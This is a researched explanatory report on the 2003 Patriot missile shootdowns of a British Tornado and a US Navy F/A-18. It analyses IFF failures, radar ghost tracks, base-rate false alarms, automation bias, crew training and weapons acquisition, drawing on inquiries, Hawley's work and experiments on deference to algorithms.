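It is unclear when the fault began. The ground check before engine start was satisfactory but covered only Mode 4. An RAF unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, reported no problem with ZG710. That is weak evidence that the transponder was working at take-off, because the unit may have failed to query the aircraft or to notice that it did not reply. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered a single IFF query during the whole mission. McCarthy points out that controllers commonly query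 aircraft as they enter controlled airspace, and asks why nobody noticed the lack of replies during a flight to Baghdad and back.

Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. The board also criticised the aircrew instructions on flying without IFF as misleading. Clearer instructions would probably not have saved this crew, because they thought their IFF was working.

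ZG710 was flying at the published speed and height for a return to Ali Al Salem. The return procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. The board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if they had. The coroner also criticised the battery's position, asking why it stood so close to a busy flight path. Responsibility was split between two headquarters. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander at Camp Doha had operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defence. Planning broke down even though both headquarters had liaison staff.

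The board stated outright only that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It said a delay would "probably" have led to reclassification, a better air picture would have made recognition more likely, and a different procedure "might" have changed the route. A working transponder was therefore the surest safeguard, but it was also the one everybody was already relying on.

### What each level of command believed

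McCarthy reached a similar conclusion more systematically, in a thesis that applies STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), a method devised by McCarthy's supervisor, Nancy Leveson. STAMP treats an accident as a sign that some control was missing or ineffective, whereas many accident investigations trace a chain of events back to a broken part or a human error. For each level of an organisation, the analyst asks which dangers that level should have prevented, what instructions it gave, what feedback it received, and how its understanding of the situation differed from the facts.

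The method identifies a series of mistaken beliefs in the case of ZG710. The aircrew believed that their IFF was working. Their air wing believed this too because of the ground check, and assumed that anyone who noticed a later fault would tell the pilots. The Patriot crew believed that Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft, and battalion headquarters may have thought the same when it let the battery work alone. The combined headquarters in Qatar, which commanded the whole war, believed that ground checks were sufficient. These beliefs all depended on one transponder, and none of these people had a reliable way of learning that it had failed.

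McCarthy also finds that a second check was less independent than it looked. Ground crew who test an aircraft's IFF would presumably use the codes they have just loaded, so the test would show that the equipment works but not whether the codes are correct. McCarthy therefore recommends a test by someone with a separate source for the codes.

McCarthy had no new evidence about the shootdown. The facts come from the ministry's six-page summary and a later US review, and some of the beliefs described in the reanalysis are conjecture, especially the battalion's. The reanalysis is most useful for showing that repairing the transponder would not have fixed the underlying weakness, because the next aircraft with a silent fault would have been in the same danger.

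### Which failures needed a coalition

Most of the failures could have occurred within one country's forces. The classification criteria, the crew's training and the late delivery of the communications suite were American problems, and they would have endangered an American aircraft with a dead transponder just as much. A Patriot unit also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. The missing cockpit warning and the limited ground check were British problems. Even the poor coordination of flight routes with battery positions was a failure between air and land commands, much like the one between the US Air Force and Army in 1994.

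The coalition mattered mainly because RAF crews had to fly over a battery whose settings and rules came from another country's army, and they had little power over either. After the accident, the senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Britain would discuss rules of engagement with its coalition partners. Allies should have that discussion before they share an airspace, when each can still ask how the other's missiles will respond to an aircraft that does not reply.

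The division between countries also slowed the investigation. Britain's target for such inquiries was 14 weeks, but this one took 12 months, according to the House of Commons *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The board waited for a study of the Tornado's IFF by QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and struggled to get American technical data in a format that British systems could read.

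The British board could not order the US Army to change Patriot. The ministry published five of the board's 12 recommendations, and none of those five directly changed the battery's software, rules or training. Three were to research the Tornado's IFF, to coordinate more closely between the people who planned airspace and those who used it, and to use the report in Britain's wider study of lessons from the war. The other two were to give the American investigating boards the full report, and to have British liaison officers at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, follow up on what the Americans did.

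### The British and American conclusions

Both countries announced their conclusions on 14 May 2004. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody faced charges or discipline.

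In London the same day, the junior defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament in a written statement that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). He cited the failed IFF, the wide classification criteria, and rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft without a working transponder.

The two accounts are consistent on the facts. The British board also found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, and it accepted that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. But Central Command's published conclusion covered only the crew's compliance and the aircraft's fault, while the British board also asked why a crew that followed its rules could kill an ally. That question is more useful for preventing a recurrence, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe system has to cope when they do. The American announcement was only a short news release and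 does not represent everything that US investigators thought. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator control over Patriot.

### Changes to aircraft and launchers

The head of RAF Strike Command added three recommendations to the board's list: every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, the Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure, and commanders should review how the different forces coordinated their use of airspace. The check after take-off would catch existing faults, and the cockpit warning would catch those that develop later. With either, the crew of ZG710 could have known to use the procedures for a failed IFF. McCarthy also proposes IFF checks whenever an aircraft passes to a new controller, and safe-passage corridors that every air defence system can display.

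The RAF planned to fit newer IFF equipment to 40 Tornado GR4s in 2004 and to the whole fleet by mid-2007, FlightGlobal reported. This would reduce the chance that a Tornado would not reply to an IFF signal, but it would not change how a Patriot battery treated one that didn't.

According to Hawley, American commanders in the Gulf made a quicker change by having Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This gave commanders time to look at a track again, but no new information about what it was.

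## The Patriot system that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003

A day or two after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf after its radar locked onto the F-16. The pilot used an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon that Patriot's software had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* and Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* date the attack to 24 March, but a later Fox News report, *Centcom Patriot May Have Been Responsible for Downed U.S. Fighter Jet*, gives 25 March.

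The pilot believed the battery was Iraqi, according to the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot's performance in the war (2005). Allied pilots had also become nervous about Patriot. Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, reported that more than a few had to take evasive action after a Patriot radar locked onto them. They also called AWACS crews to get the battery to break its lock.

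On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. He was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* with another F/A-18. Shortly before, he had written to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Dallas television reporter who had spent part of the war with a Patriot battalion.

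### An order to get ready

By then, Patriot units were keeping their launchers on standby, a precaution commanders had introduced after the Tornado loss. Because the system was still in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready allowed it to fire at any qualifying track already on the screen, without anyone approving a shot at that particular target.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised engagements from the battalion's command centre, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted them to be prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know they were in that mode or forgot in the rush.

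The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. As a PAC-3 nears the predicted meeting point, it switches on its own seeker to find the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found White's F/A-18, which was close by. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers, but the system would not have fired without approval. The crews believed a missile was coming and might well have approved the shot, but they would have had one more chance to check the track. Hawley's broader criticism is that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement. Commanders had improvised one by using a launcher setting meant for something else.

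The last safeguard was to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, because it thought there had been enough evidence of the mistake. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and they destroyed his aircraft less than ten seconds later, according to his father's account in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In that time, the director would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, doubt a track that everybody else believed, and send the order to abort.

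### Central Command's version

US Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004, 20 months after the shootdown. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

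According to the Post, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, but in the summary's own wording, quoted by NBC News, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and the launch followed. The summary also says that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status, without giving details. Its wording is closer to Hawley's account than the Post's paraphrase is, because an order to enter launch status is not necessarily an order to fire.

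The two accounts still differ on whether the command centre staff intended to fire. Central Command's summary describes staff who had to launch an interceptor quickly, whereas Hawley describes a director who only wanted to be ready. Depending on which account is right, automatic mode either carried out the staff's decision to fire or fired without anyone having made that decision.

Riggs supports Hawley's account of the launch. His unnamed Army sources told him that the order to bring the launchers up "cocked the gun" and started an automated launch before the soldiers could check the target's speed. However, Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown. He also reports that the Tornado appeared on radar as a cruise missile, which contradicts the British inquiry's finding that the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. His sources said that none of the battalion's data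 recorders were working, so the evidence that could settle the matter may not exist.

The accounts also conflict on what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken a real aircraft for a missile, in which case better classification might have prevented the shootdown. Hawley thinks they were following a false track and the interceptor found the aircraft by chance. If so, an IFF query directed at the supposed missile could have gone unanswered even if White's transponder was working, because there was no aircraft at that position.

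CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, lists the case among its examples of fallible human judgment (CNA 2018). Hawley treats it as a failure to prepare people to supervise automation. His explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because the director's order was dangerous only in combination with the batteries' mode. Directors can learn what an order will do in each mode, and designers can separate preparing a launcher from authorising it to fire. Telling people to use better judgment would not bring about either change. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so commanders apparently did not follow the Army board's recommendation of a reprimand.

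### Missiles that were not there

The battalion had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion. Riggs was in its operations centre in Kuwait when soldiers saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the radar showed missiles where there was nothing, and the battalion's commander could not get an explanation from Raytheon's representative.

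According to an Army lessons-learned report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. The U.S. Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) confirms that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about such anomalies. Sharing the reports might have led to a remedy sooner, but the crews near Karbala did not need them to learn that false tracks existed, since their own battalion had already seen many.

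Those crews had reasons to take this track seriously. Riggs's sources say it did not resemble the earlier false tracks. The display showed several batteries tracking the missile, a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. Intelligence briefings had also predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the area.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two Patriot radars tracking the same aircraft could have interfered with each other and produced such tracks. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it treats the echo of another radar's pulse as its own, it calculates the wrong distance and displays a "ghost" target.

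In Postol's example, the second radar's pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in that time. The radar calculates distance as half of a pulse's round trip, so it places the ghost about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. Because the line of sight slopes upward, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft, and its greater distance makes the same change of angle look like faster movement. Postol calculates that, for some flight paths and radar positions, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

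This is a hypothesis, and Postol labels it as one in his title. He used estimated battery positions and had no recording of the engagement. During the war, he had instead suspected a problem in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals. The ghost explanation fits Hawley's account of radar interference, and it could partly reconcile that account with Central Command's, since the false track would have come from the real F/A-18. It doesn't explain as easily why two batteries seemed to agree. Each radar would show a ghost along its own line of sight, so the two ghosts need not have appeared in the same place, although the command centre might have merged them anyway.

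Riggs's sources say that a battery about 100 miles further south saw the other F/A-18's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time because they were further from the front, and they examined the flight data and did not fire. Riggs does not report what they saw, but if the data showed an aircraft's speed, that would be evidence against a ghost that moved like a missile.

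The next day, the screen at the battery involved in the shootdown showed 15 apparent ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was allowed to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers' distrust probably saved lives, but ignoring a real missile could have been fatal.

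### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board's task force found that the shootdowns involved complex chains of failures, and that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It still identified shortfalls in three areas: identification friend or foe (IFF), the sharing of air pictures, and how Patriot operated.

The encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, had performed "very poorly". Training exercises had already shown this, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support for a lasting fix. Allied forces have since been replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5. Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, likewise said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had revealed problems with identifying friendly forces as early as the beginning of the 1990s. Better IFF would have helped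 the Tornado most. It is less certain that it would have helped White, because the Patriot crew that shot him down thought they were firing at a missile, which would not be expected to answer an IFF signal.

The second weakness was that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis warships shared information poorly. The communication links and software needed to exchange data and match up their tracks did not exist, though people tended to assume that the systems did both. The task force wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection.

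The F/A-18 case complicates this diagnosis because two batteries and a command centre were in contact, and exchanging reports strengthened their mistake. They needed information from a different kind of sensor, or from somebody who knew where the Navy's aircraft were. The absence of a missile warning from another system would still have proved little. According to the Army's 2003 information paper, warnings had failed to reach units over data links, and Patriot would probably be the only system to detect a short-range missile.

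The task force's third criticism was that Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. The system worked largely automatically, and the task force wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

Coyle asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. The task force notes that Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role against aircraft. But a stricter ban on firing at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado crew or White, because in both cases the Patriot crews believed they were firing at missiles.

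### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days the task force considered, and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The task force rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a rare error can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1 percent of friendly flights made Patriot report a missile. That would produce 41 false alarms. If the system also detected all nine real missiles, there would be 50 alarms in total:

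41 ÷ (41 + 9) = 0.82

So 82 percent of the alarms would be for friendly aircraft, even though the system correctly handled 99.9 percent of friendly flights. For half the alarms to be real, the error rate would have to fall to nine in 41,000 friendly flights, or about one in 4,600.

The 0.1 percent is not an estimate of Patriot's real error rate. Riggs refers to hundreds of false tracks, which would make the proportion of false alarms even higher, but many of those tracks did not correspond to real aircraft. Hawley counts two fratricides among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. That figure covers only the alarms on which a unit fired, and crews held fire on many others.

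The calculation also shows why agreement between batteries was so persuasive. If a second battery independently made an error on one flight in 1,000, both would be wrong about the same flight only once in a million flights, and a confirmed alarm would almost certainly be a real missile. But if whatever caused the first battery's error also caused the second's, confirmation would add nothing, and 82 percent of confirmed alarms would still be friendly aircraft. The two batteries near Karbala used the same kind of radar and software to watch the same airspace. If Postol's hypothesis is right, the presence of a second radar could have caused the false track that it seemed to confirm.

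The number of batteries also made errors more likely. The task force put the deployment at about 60 fire units, each a group of radar and launchers that can conduct an engagement. Elsewhere it listed up to 40 American units and 22 from four coalition countries. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts 54 batteries, 41 of them American. On either count, many batteries could observe the same flight, and the task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

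### Taking away the authority to fire

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that the units could then engage a target only with specific approval from Air Force controllers.

The new rule let somebody with a wider air picture refuse a shot, and it removed the self-defence exception under which the crew in Kuwait had fired at the Tornado. But a rule about who may approve a shot works only if the system does not fire until someone approves. By Hawley's account, White died because of an order that was not meant as permission to fire. The same accident could have happened under the new rule if somebody had returned a launcher to ready in automatic mode while waiting for the Air Force to answer.

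The restriction also made Patriot much less useful for its main job, shooting down ballistic missiles, because they often arrive too quickly for a battery to request and receive approval. In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of use. He says Patriot units launched no more interceptors during the war and that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the military should have stopped using the system until it understood why Patriot was hitting aircraft. If commanders had done this after the Tornado loss, White would probably have survived. But they would have given up a defence that was working well against missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and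 none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first interception, on 20 March, with protecting a camp that held 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. By the end of 2004, the Army had begun equipping Patriot battalions' command centres with satellite radios, which gave them voice and data links to the headquarters that identifies targets and authorises engagements. A faster link shortens the time it takes to ask for permission, but someone at the headquarters still has to look at the track and decide before the incoming missile lands.

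## What the US Army learned about supervising Patriot

In 2003, two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in Iraq were fratricides. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, blamed a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert for the moment they were needed, describing their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The resulting study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes its methods and conclusions. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.

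The 18 percent rate that prompted the study is a poor estimate of how often Patriot hits friendly aircraft. Even if every engagement carried the same risk, two friendly aircraft hit in 11 engagements would be compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 52 percent. *Machine Failing* gives a rate of three out of 12, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 whose pilot attacked a Patriot radar, although no Patriot fired in that incident.

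Vane wanted the project to explain how the air defence branch had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct them again. Over the summer and autumn of 2004, the project staff read the documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. They briefed him in October.

Hawley's team started from two disasters and the premise that they were almost inevitable, so they were likely to find causes wherever they looked. They also made no systematic comparison with crews who had held fire. Hawley can partly answer the charge of hindsight, because in 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army about automated air defence. A warrant officer on the Army's own investigation later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". His explanation therefore came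 before the events, but he also led the study that confirmed it.

### How the Army got there

The project's causal model begins with what the staff called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew. The designers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and machine would be together.

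An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more objects to confuse with one another, and a mistaken shot matters far more outside a nuclear war. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army judged it a success, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

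Tests before the war had revealed Patriot's misclassification problem, and developers kept seeking technical fixes for it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors but never tested whether they could. Meanwhile, it cut their training and put less experienced people in the crews. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

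The remaining training consisted largely of drills. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they got it right. Because they could pass the drill, they and their commanders believed they were ready. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

The last and least certain link in the model is automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output, shown by failing to check it or to act on contrary evidence. In 2003 the Tornado's silence and the matching reports near Karbala seemed to confirm the machine's labels, so neither group of soldiers ignored clear evidence that it was wrong. The unwarranted trust was mostly the Army's, and crews that shared it were doing as they had been taught. Hawley similarly warns against blaming the operators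 too much.

### Why supervising is harder than operating

Tracking aircraft by hand keeps an operator aware of what is in the sky. In supervisory control, a person oversees an automated process and intervenes when needed. The supervisor has less to do from minute to minute but more indicators to watch, and people are bad at watching closely for hours while nothing happens. When something does happen, they first have to work out what the machine has been doing. Hawley gives the decision time for the Tornado as less than ten seconds, but even the minute given by the British inquiry is little time for a bored supervisor to catch up and decide.

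Intervening is also hard. Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, so a crew cannot easily let it handle one part of an engagement while they control another. Bode and Watts add that supervisors may have no working understanding of how the system reaches its conclusions. They would then be second-guessing it with information it selected for them.

Experience does not solve the problem, because reliable machines give people little practice at catching errors. If software mislabels one friendly flight in 2,000 and an operator sees 200 flights a week, the operator will see an error once every ten weeks on average. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Making the software more accurate can therefore make its supervisor less useful. Simulators can present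 errors more often, but the situations that most need a skilled person are also the hardest to anticipate and simulate.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A simple formula shows why. Let *m* be the probability that the machine labels a friendly aircraft as a threat, and *a* the probability that the crew then lets the shot go ahead. The probability of fratricide is

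*m* × *a*

If the crew approves everything the machine recommends, *a* is 1 and the crew has no effect on the result. Semi-automatic mode then differs from automatic mode only in the time it takes to press a button. A rule requiring a person at the console therefore guarantees little. Patriot has long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", and in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the control station.

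By 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work, and he thought it was unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still favours a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm a crew that trusted the machine too little and kept interfering.

### What the Army changed, and what it left

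In 2004 the project recommended rethinking how operators, commanders and software divided the work, so that soldiers made the real firing decisions. It also recommended developing more expert crews. A month later the Defense Science Board gave similar advice and added that crews should train on confusing situations that included surprises.

The Army acted on part of this. It added oversight to the chain of people who decide on an engagement, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and began teaching crews how to query the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. The Army also tried a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the room from which a Navy cruiser fights, so that the decision would no longer be left to two people in a van.

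In 2006, the Army ran an operational test of new software written to correct the problems of the Iraq war, and the project staff watched the test unit prepare. Soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the required performance. During the test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Test planners rewrote events to suit what the crews could manage, which made the results less informative. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided, but this problem was mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

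Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager must submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can tell the commands responsible but cannot require them to respond. For two decades, Army assessors tended to record problems with human performance as training issues to be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

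In 2017 Hawley reported that courses were still not substantially longer, that the Army had not adopted the recommended new training methods, and that routine reassignments moved soldiers on before they became proficient. The old errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. His account covers 14 years in which the Army knew what had gone wrong, but it ends in 2017, so it is not evidence about today's crews.

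### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

Hawley's conclusions rest on one weapon and his own long involvement with it. Experiments can test part of the argument by estimating *a*, the chance that a person accepts a wrong recommendation.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from a few visible features whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the features were partly or fully hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised the source of the advice, whether it was correct,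 and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the rate depended on their background in AI. It was an estimated 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, a short introductory course could leave an operator more inclined to defer to the machine than no course would.

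But the curve doesn't separate automation bias from sensible reliance on the algorithm, because changing an answer is a good decision when the advice is right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

A follow-up study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*, comes closer to the Army's problem. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

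| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On the third row, the closest to *a*, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow the algorithm into an error. The estimate adjusts for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was not (4.6 percent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Relying on such descriptions is useful if they are accurate, but Patriot crews heard only that their system was reliable, so the same habit would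 have made them trust it more.

The figure in the last row of the table seems to include rounds in which the algorithm merely agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change. That makes it weaker evidence for Kahn and colleagues' interpretation, which is that distrust of good advice was widespread and West Point had done nothing to reduce it. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, so about 524 of these rounds would have involved one (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis includes 516 rounds. If it had included only disagreements, the total should have been much lower.

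The study also does not show that training made the difference, because West Point selects its students and the cadets were far better at the task to begin with. In the analysis, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the researchers had not separately measured whatever protected the cadets.

The task was also easier than a Patriot crew's in the ways that matter most to Hawley. It took a median of 12 minutes, so participants had little time to become bored. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas errors are hardest to catch when they are rare. Participants also saw the aircraft and made their own judgment before receiving the algorithm's advice, while a Patriot crew sees the machine's label first and may have nothing to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails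 to act because the machine raised no alarm. The experiment is good evidence that some people can reject a bad recommendation when they have independent information, but it provides little evidence of how well a crew would do so fifteen hours into a quiet shift.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that a crew's automation bias, its tendency to defer to the machine, depends on doctrine, training and certification and not only on human nature. The paper compares Patriot with Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, which can also automate an engagement from tracking to firing. It describes the Army's way of using Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's way of using Aegis as biased towards the human.

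The Navy's approach has its own dangers. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar, several times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado. The *Vincennes* crew would probably have held fire if they had trusted their display, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 might have spared the Tornado if they had distrusted theirs. Crews therefore need to know which of a machine's outputs are dependable, because telling them to trust machines more, or less, would not prevent both accidents.

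Even the *Vincennes* is not a clear case of people overruling a machine. *Machine Failing* cites a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. If so, the crew believed the computer's answer without realising it was about a different aircraft.

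The comparison between the services is also limited because they differ in more than culture. A cruiser's crew is larger than a Patriot van's and defends a different kind of target. The comparison still shows that the Army could have used Patriot differently. The Army evidently came to see this, since the Fire Coordination Center borrowed from the Navy's arrangement.

### Errors that precede the crew

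*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that focusing on crews overlooks an earlier cause, the "waterfall" method of purchasing. Under this method, officials settle the requirements first, contractors build to them, and users try the result only near the end.

His best evidence concerns the *Vincennes*. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had used earlier systems at sea during the Vietnam War. The company refused, partly for sensible reasons such as limited screen space and the risk of overloading the operator, so crews in combat had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

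In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the battery's software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. The crews did not know about the error and could not have detected it in time from the console, however closely they watched.

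*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, applies the same reasoning to newer weapons. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes certification before the government awards a contract.

Ding's positive example is less persuasive. During the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own unit that develops programs in short cycles with user feedback. This shows that the military can acquire software differently, but people who use a scheduling tool give constant feedback, while a missile battery may go years without encountering the situation that exposes a flaw.

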